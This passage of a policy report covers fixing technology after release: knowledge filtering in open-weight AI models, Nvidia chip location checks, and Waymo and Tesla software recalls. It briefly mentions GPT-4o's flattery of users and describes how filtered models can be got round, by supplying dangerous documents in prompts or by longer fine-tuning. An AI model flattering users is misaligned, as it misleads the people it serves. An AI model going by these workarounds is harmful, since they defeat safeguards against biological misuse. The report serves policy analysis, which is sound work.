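The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. Unlike a model trained to refuse, a filtered model lacks the knowledge, so an attacker has to supply it.

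That protection has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, so a user could get round the filter by supplying the right documents or a search tool that finds them. An attacker with more data and computing power could also train the model for longer than the researchers did. Filtering also works better on specialised knowledge than on general skill. Removing papers on pathogens leaves a model able to write ordinary code, but the ability to find flaws in software is closely tied to the ability to write it. Zhuo and colleagues make this point about cyberattacks, which often rely more on reasoning about an unfamiliar system than on remembered examples.

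### The case for open weights

People who hold a model's weights can examine them directly, and some of the research above depended on this access. Carlini and colleagues could check their method because the true last layers of GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA were available to compare with the ones they recovered. Outside researchers can also fine-tune an open-weight model as an attacker would and publish what they find, without needing the developer's permission.

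A local copy also protects its user from changes a provider makes alone. A company running its own model would have kept working on 12 June, when Anthropic cut off Fable 5, and would not have needed to adapt to the new checks on reasoning. It can test an update for as long as it likes and keep the old version if the new one breaks something. Its prompts can stay on its own machines, unlike those of the Kimi customers whose conversations Moonshot allegedly passed to Claude.

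Because a developer can't update copied models, a malicious user can also keep a version with a known fault. A developer can reduce that risk by first offering a model only as a hosted service, repairing the faults that users discover, and then publishing the weights of the repaired version. This would help more with a fault as visible as GPT-4o's flattery than with an ability that people discover only after years of connecting the model to new tools.

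## Nvidia chips: adding location checks to hardware already installed

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, loses physical control of each chip it sells, much as a developer loses control of a model that people download. But the chips only run firmware that Nvidia has digitally signed, and recent ones also contain a secret key that identifies them. Nvidia can therefore write an update that helps locate chips already installed, provided their owners install it.

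The US government wants to know where the chips are because it restricts which countries can buy the most advanced ones, and smugglers get round the restrictions after the sale. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, then someone relabels them and ships them to China. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

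Nobody knows how many chips reach China this way. The research group Epoch AI ran simulations based on indictments and press investigations, and estimated that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Nvidia said in October that the diversion found by the authorities and the press was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has. Shipping records can't settle the question, because smugglers have every reason to keep their shipments out of them. The non-profit C4ADS searched several years of these records and traced just $13.4 million of advanced Nvidia chips through South-East Asia.

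Inspectors can visit data centres and check serial numbers, but smugglers can deceive them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men had already shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Even if a replica passed a visual check, it couldn't produce a signature from the real chip's secret key.

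### How a reply time limits distance

A ping-based check uses that key and a clock:

1. An operator sets up a "landmark" server at a known place, near where the chip is supposed to be.
2. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts timing.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its built-in key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip. A recording of an earlier reply would fail, because the number is new each time.
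5. The operator uses the round-trip time to calculate the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark.

The signature is a form of remote attestation. The calculation is

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

where the division by two is needed because the signal travels there and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds), the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

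Suppose a company has registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. The Chinese city of Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from the same landmark.

| Reply time | Greatest distance | Could the chip be in Kuala Lumpur? | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | No, it is closer to Singapore | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Yes | No |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Yes | Yes |

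Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables don't run straight, network equipment holds messages briefly, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A dishonest owner can also delay the reply on purpose. These delays enlarge the circle in which the chip might be, but they can't make a distant chip appear close.

A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) concludes that a slow reply can't show that a chip is outside a forbidden region. If a landmark in Beijing receives a reply after 60 ms, the chip could be in Singapore, or it could be next door with a delay added by its owner. Regulators therefore have to ask for a fast reply to a landmark somewhere the chip is allowed to be.

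Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Precision depends on how close the landmarks are. The same paper reports locating one of Nvidia's recent B200 chips to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, but an older V100 only to within 298 km, because its nearest reliable landmark was farther away. Either level of precision would usually be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one side of a land border from the other.

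Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals often can't get through data-centre walls and that people can fake them. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring systems keep checking that they are still together. These checks don't reveal where the systems are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid notice.

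### Ways round the check

The distance calculation fails if someone copies a chip's key, because another machine in the permitted place can then answer for it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* instead identifies a chip by a physical "fingerprint", which also works on rented chips that don't offer customers the built-in attestation. The fingerprint gives weaker guarantees, and both methods depend on the owner's cooperation, because someone with physical control of a chip can refuse to run the test.

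Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who takes control of a landmark can report false times, and that smugglers could use private high-speed fibre to make a chip seem closer than it is. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the fibre method works only if the operator has assumed a lower speed. An operator might do that to get a tighter estimate, since ordinary internet traffic takes detours. If the operator assumes 100,000 km per second, a 10 ms reply appears to put the chip within 500 km, when a chip on a direct line could be 1,000 km away. Using the full speed of light in fibre mostly prevents this, but makes the circles larger.

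Location checks also work only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, but smugglers often divert chips in transit. For such cases, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, could pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. They think this would add little work for data centres, which already replace faulty chips.

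If every chip has to report, one that fails to do so can suggest that it is missing. BIS would need a register of each chip's owner and intended location so that it could investigate chips that never report. If reporting is voluntary, BIS can't tell a missing chip from one whose owner didn't want the software.

### What it would cost and achieve

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded in 2024 that a software-only system seemed feasible and relatively cheap. It estimated that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers. At about $25,000 each, the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, that is $25 to $125 per chip each year. A trial on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers rented from Google, so the operator may not have to build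 its own network.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. In it, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen conclude that the US could deploy location checks "for a feasible but non-trivial cost". They expect the checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but think people debating the checks have paid too little attention to their weaknesses. They found ping-based checks more robust than other remote methods, including video inspections and mailing chips in. Pings also become cheaper relative to physical inspections as the number of chips grows. But CSET still wants physical inspections to follow up the leads, so the system would cost more than the servers alone.

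CSET also recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, so that regulators can compare the results before requiring one. In the long run, it wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. An independent organisation certified by BIS would run the servers, because Nvidia would otherwise be checking its own customers and might lose sales if it found smuggled chips.

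None of these estimates measures how much smuggling would fall. Even if all law-abiding data centre operators installed a location check, it could have little effect on smuggling, because people with smuggled chips will try to avoid it, just as people who want to misuse a downloaded model will try to avoid its safety updates.

### What an update can add, and what needs new hardware

An update can only use features already built into the chip. The H100 has a built-in key, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that location checks could be put into use in as little as six months. Critics of compulsory tracking reply that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Both estimates can be right because the simplest checks don't require a new design.

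More ambitious proposals would stop a chip from working without permission, or protect it against someone with tools and physical access. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes adding a licensing system through a firmware update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a retrofit that places a secure processor beside the AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. Trying to open the enclosure or extract the key might destroy the chip.

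| Change | What it requires | Estimated time | Possible on chips already sold? | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Software or firmware update, landmark servers | As little as six months | Yes, if the chip has a suitable key | Transformer, citing IAPS |
| Licensing in firmware | Firmware update, protected memory | Up to a year | Yes, if the chip has the right security features | Petrie |
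| Secure processor and enclosure | A physical part for every unit | One to two years to develop, one more to produce and fit | Yes, by retrofit | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Licensing built into the chip | New silicon | Two to four years | No | Petrie |

These are forecasts by people who favour such mechanisms or study them, and nobody has yet done any of the last three at scale. The retrofit also depends on owners bringing their chips in, which smugglers won't do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also covers chips designed to detect their location and restrict themselves in forbidden areas.

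### Offline licensing

Petrie's design works like a prepaid meter. A regulator issues each chip a small licence file that allows a certain number of clock cycles (the steps in which a chip does its work). When the chip starts up, its firmware looks for a licence that names that chip, carries the regulator's signature and has a higher number than any licence used before. If it finds one, it records the number, adds the allowance to the meter and lets the chip run. The meter counts down, and when it reaches zero the chip stops until it has another valid licence.

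Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under seven days. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can request a batch of licences by email and load them by hand. A regulator can stop a smuggled chip by refusing its next licence.

An owner could remove the meter by installing altered firmware, so the chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. An owner could also reinstall an older, signed version from before the meter existed. To prevent this, the chip stores a minimum version number, which can only increase, and refuses to load any version below it. Nvidia's public documents indicate that the H100 has both protections.

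The chip also needs somewhere safe to record which licences it has used. Petrie suggests memory whose bits can each be set only once, but thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years at one licence a week. Longer licences would use up the memory more slowly, but would also let a smuggled chip run for longer before it stopped. Owners could also stockpile licences. To limit this, a regulator could require signed proof from the chip, before issuing more licences, that it has used the old ones.

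Petrie concedes that someone with physical access could defeat a firmware-only system, perhaps by interfering with the circuits that count cycles. Petrie hopes such an attack would need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

The bigger obstacle is getting the firmware onto chips that people already own. Once an owner installs it and raises the minimum version number, the chip can't return to older firmware, but an owner who plans to break the rules has no reason to install it. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These measures would work on a large cloud company that buys chips every year, but would do little about a shell company that expects to disappear or chips already in China. Firmware licensing would be most useful on new chips, which could leave the factory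 with the meter installed.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has taken the less drastic course of requiring location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight members of the House from both parties introduced a matching bill on 15 May, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The original bill would have taken effect within 180 days of becoming law. A revised draft from that July, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed a year and gave companies a choice of methods:

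- regular inspections or stock counts at the buyer's approved site;
- regular certification by a US-based company that it still securely controls all its chips;
- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Commerce Secretary decides can establish location with significant confidence.

Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user, or shown signs of tampering.

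Under the draft, a chip needs one of these mechanisms before someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already running in a data centre abroad would not obviously need one if it stays there. The draft lets the Commerce Secretary verify where exported chips are and keep a register of them, but it does not require their owners to install an update. The Act would therefore apply to existing chips mostly when they are next exported or transferred.

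Industry groups objected from the start. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026, the association described the requirements as new, untested and "potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee nevertheless approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

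Nvidia had been less doubtful in private, according to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) relays what Foster told *MIT Technology Review*. He said that when he raised the bill's anti-smuggling measures in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives answered, in effect, "yes, of course we can do it". Foster is an interested party, and he said Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Foster's account fits the product Nvidia was already offering.

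Support for the Chip Security Act grew in November after new reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer that US authorities are investigating over alleged chip smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate. Senators had already added the act and two other chip export measures to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

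By 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence bill, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. People familiar with the negotiations said the text had changed little. Congress still had to publish the final bill and vote on it, but it had passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Commerce Department would then write the detailed rules, which would determine how much a company could rely on paperwork and stock counts instead of pings.

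### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install the software to monitor the condition and performance of their chips, and it can also estimate where the chips are from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported at the time that the feature would start with Blackwell, then the newest generation, and that Nvidia was looking at ways to support the older Ampere and Hopper chips (the H100 is a Hopper chip). Nvidia confirmed that the tool could identify the country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

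At first, customers could choose whether to use Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia said it would require some overseas "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to install it. When the Commerce Department conducts an audit, the tool will verify which chips these companies have and where the chips are. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips.

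That is a small share of the millions of data-centre chips Nvidia has sold, and most of those customers presumably chose the tool to manage their equipment. The new requirement is better targeted, because overseas cloud companies are among the main suspects. Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised by Epoch AI, suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. A compulsory check on all the chips could have exposed such a gap.

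The requirement's effectiveness will depend on what happens to a customer that doesn't comply. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures. Nvidia could refuse to sell that customer more chips, but the customer could still use the ones it had. Nvidia also runs the servers, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

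### The dispute over an off-switch

Neither the Act nor Fleet Intelligence gives the US a way to disable a chip it finds in the wrong country, so a chip found in China would keep working. Officials would have to investigate and, if they could identify a culprit within reach, prosecute or cut off future supplies.

Supporters of an off-switch want to remove that benefit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that shut down or limit themselves if they move to an unauthorised area, or that need regular permission to keep running. Smugglers would have less to gain, because their buyers could not count on the chips for long. The proposal aims to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, and acknowledges that some people will defeat the controls. Petrie adds that regulators could hold back licences more widely if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous abilities. He also thinks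 the mechanism might let chipmakers sell to customers whom the export rules now exclude, since the government could stop the chips later.

In 2025, Nvidia publicly denied that its chips contained kill switches or hidden "backdoors" for outsiders, and argued that both were a bad idea. A switch that lets an operator stop chips remotely is a serious security risk, because an attacker who gains the operator's access can stop them too, perhaps in thousands of data centres at once.

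An expiring licence carries less of this risk than a remote shutdown command. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could make licences to keep smuggled chips running, but could not use the key to turn off other people's chips. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators to make theft harder. But if an attack or an ordinary fault stopped the regulator from issuing licences, every chip would eventually halt when its licences ran out. Owners could protect themselves by keeping a few weeks of spare licences, but this would delay an emergency shutdown by the same amount of time.

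False alarms matter much more if a failed location check also switches the chip off. Suppose a network fault makes 100 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre reply too slowly. If the check only reports the failure, the operator can test those chips again, but an automatic shutdown would stop them and possibly a training run that depends on all 10,000. Because a slow reply can have causes other than a chip's location, it isn't enough reason on its own to disable a chip.

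China was suspicious of Nvidia's chips before the US had required even location checks. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denied the claims. Four months later, it announced location software that customers could choose to install. No evidence of a remote shutdown has emerged.

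Buyers in friendly countries may have similar worries. They might turn to Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, although its chips are still worse than Nvidia's and it cannot make as many. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 showed them how suddenly the US government can act against foreign users. A data centre that owned its chips could switch to another model after such an order, but not if the chips also needed American permission to run.

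The July 2025 draft of the Act responds to these fears. It does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require location hardware on the chip or anything that may hinder the chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would restrict where a chip works). This wording limits how officials may read the Act, but doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch or a later law from requiring one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, overstates this limit by describing the bill as explicitly forbidding kill switches.

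Foster has said he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require operators of advanced chips to have a licence, and each chip to verify its licence before going online. The bill would bring offline licensing, or something close to it, before Congress. It would also strengthen the argument of foreign buyers who see location checks as a first step towards an off-switch.

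## Waymo and Tesla: recalls of driving software

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns every car it runs, so unlike Nvidia, it doesn't have to wait for buyers to accept a software update. Between December 2025 and June 2026, it filed three recalls because its cars drove past stopped school buses, into flooded roads and into closed freeway lanes. Its corrections reached the whole fleet, one of them on the day of the incident, but cars later passed more school buses and entered more closed lanes. In its Autopilot recall of December 2023, Tesla instead had to get drivers to pay more attention to the road by changing the software on about two million cars that its customers owned.

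### What a recall requires when the fault is in software

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, does not approve new technology in advance, as it told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution for *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). It investigates possible defects once the vehicles are on the road.

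"Recall" refers to a set of legal duties. The repair itself may be an over-the-air update, so a software recall need not take a car off the road. Waymo recalled software in 2024 because its cars could fail to avoid a pole, and NHTSA (2024) recorded that the company had updated all 672 affected units by 6 June.

A manufacturer starts a recall by filing a defect report, called a Part 573 report after the regulation that requires it. The report gives the number of vehicles, the danger, the events that led to the recall and the planned repair. NHTSA publishes it, so anyone can read the company's account of what went wrong. NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the duties that follow. The manufacturer must show NHTSA a draft of its letter to owners at least five days before mailing it. It must then file eight quarterly progress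 reports and three annual ones. It must also describe the remedy. Waymo had not done this, so NHTSA told the company to amend its report.

NHTSA can still question a remedy after the manufacturer has delivered it by opening a "recall query", in which it can demand crash data, test results and internal documents. It has opened queries into Waymo's school-bus fix and Tesla's Autopilot fix.

### Stopped school buses

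Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Some Waymo cars slowed down or stopped for these buses but set off again too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The driving software has features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and moved the car forward.

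Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first case it knows of came on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, a safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent repair outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing 18 days after the approval. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

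The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta school district told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it had recorded six violations since May. Any that happened before the release must have had another cause.

Waymo did not restrict its cars while it prepared the fix. On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked it to stop operating during the hours when children get on and off buses. The district had documented 19 violations by then. In one, a Waymo drove past a school bus just after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

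Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the 19 violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured the district about its software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. The later cases are harder to attribute to an unfinished installation. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district had counted a 20th citation by 1 December and said Waymo had refused to stop operating during the hours the district requested. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) gives a total of 24 by 20 January 2026.

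Waymo filed its recall only after NHTSA had asked about one. In an email of 24 November, an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo had stopped operating at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later, and the company filed its report on 10 December. By then every car had been running the new software for at least 23 days, so the recall did not speed up the repair. It gave the public an explanation and gave NHTSA a remedy to hold Waymo to.

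The hotfix could not have removed the cause of at least one later violation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Preventing a repeat would require changing how remote staff work or how much the car relies on their answers.

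On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported that the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A complete fix would have left few or no incidents, but this one may still have reduced their rate. The August release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA could count almost a year of incidents afterwards. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following year, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by three-quarters.

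Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That suggests an improvement, though schools were closed for part of that time and police can cite a car only if someone reports or records the violation.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross but only slowed the car. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026).

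Waymo restricted the fleet the same day. As it explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It decided on 24 April to issue a recall and first reported it on 1 May, 11 days after the incident. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

The response looks slower when measured from an earlier incident. WSOC-TV reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in San Antonio on 4 April, 16 days before the restriction. Waymo's chronology omits that incident, possibly because the recall concerns only higher-speed roads.

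The restriction also seems to have been too narrow. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). On 11 May, NHTSA still listed the final remedy as under development.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's third recall followed two groups of incidents with different causes, which the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. A safety committee began reviewing these cases on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

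On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Better information about planned closures might not have prevented this. One passenger who rode through a construction zone in May told CBS News that his car sped up despite the signs and flashing lights.

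Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June and reported it on 12 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a construction zone.

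Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, four days before it finished the update. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July, perhaps because the cars returned to freeways before they carried passengers there.

The table gives the number of days from the first incident in each of Waymo's reports.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
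|---|---|---|---|
| First incident reported | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Driving restriction | None | 20 April (same day) | From about 20 April (9 days), and again on 19 May (38 days) |
| Decision to recall | 2 December (71 days) | 24 April (4 days) | 8 June (58 days) |
| Report to NHTSA | 10 December (79 days) | 1 May (11 days) | 12 June (62 days) |
| Software repair complete | 17 November (56 days) | Still in development on 11 May | 29 June (79 days) |

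### Restricting first and repairing later

In both 2026 recalls, Waymo first limited where its cars could drive, then worked on the software. It can limit where they drive by changing maps and operating rules, without altering how they behave in traffic, so there is less to test. New driving software takes longer because changing one behaviour can make another worse, as happened with the cars' response to school buses after the August 2025 release. After the Bay Area incidents, Waymo took one day to restrict its cars and 42 days to repair the software.

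A restriction leaves the fault in the software, much as OpenAI's edit to the system prompt left the tendency to flatter in GPT-4o's weights. A restriction works only if the company can predict where the fault will matter. Waymo can take its cars off all freeways, but school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city. For school buses, the only comparable restriction would have been to suspend the service at certain hours, as Austin asked.

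A narrow restriction proved insufficient in the autumn. Eight cars failed to recognise closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's report on Waymo's filings, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The first failure came about three months after the June repair. On 6 November, Waymo changed its operating rules to keep cars away from such closures. Three more cars entered construction areas on 9 November, and Waymo added more restrictions over the next two days.

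On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and one that had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets. Waymo filed a new recall over cars entering closed lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

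Under the DMV's order, Waymo also no longer decides by itself when its cars are ready, as it did in June. Before the cars return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another for a fault it had already fixed. In May, a police officer directing traffic had signalled one of its cars to stop. The car stopped, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and it moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished the software update on 6 November, about six months after the crash and 13 days before the recall.

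In its defence, Waymo says its cars are much safer overall than human drivers. It reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries in the cities where it operates, and Michigan Public notes that two independent analyses support its claim to be safer. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the newspaper's own analysis found Waymo's crash rate per mile falling. If Waymo's cars are safer, taking every robotaxi off the road could cause more injuries than it prevents, because people would make some of those trips in ordinary cars. But this is a much weaker argument against repairing one fault, or against keeping the cars off one type of road until Waymo has repaired it. Waymo seems to accept this, since its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses before deciding on the school-bus recall, and still went ahead with it.

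### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which maintains speed and distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must supervise it at all times. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. Tesla filed its recall two years and four months later, on 12 December 2023, and planned to start sending out the software update at about the same time.

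The recall covered 2,031,220 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. It wrote that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but was acting to resolve the investigation. It maintained that the driver operates the car and is responsible for what the car does.

NHTSA put more of the blame on the design. It found 467 relevant crashes, 13 of them fatal, and concluded that Autopilot did so much of the driving that its weak checks on drivers' attention invited misuse (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these. In 59 of the 109, it had been visible for at least five seconds (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024),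 which would usually have given an attentive driver time to react.

The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA listed in a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | Tesla's change | NHTSA's later concern |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that Autosteer has switched off | An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, so that overriding the steering also cancels cruise control | Off by default on cars already sold, and drivers can switch it on or off |
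| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | None specific |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed its sensitivity |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated forced shut-offs | None specific |
| Warnings are hard to see | Larger text, higher on the screen, on two models | None specific |

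The first problem had contributed to 111 crashes. When a driver pushed the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control kept the car moving, so nobody was steering if the driver had not noticed. With the new option on, the car slows noticeably to alert the driver. An inattentive driver who never turns the option on in the settings menu would not be protected.

### Twenty crashes after the fix

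The update spread quickly for a change to privately owned cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 remedied cars for the first quarter of 2024, or 90% of the total, and 2,007,492, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025. But a car could receive the update and have the one-pull option switched off, so these figures do not measure how many cars had every part of the remedy in use.

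On 25 April 2024, less than five months after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. The crashes were of the same three types as before: nine cars hit something ahead, six lost control on slippery roads, and five crashed after the driver accidentally overrode the steering. NHTSA's engineers also tested the warnings with the cabin camera covered and found that the update made no discernible difference to when they began.

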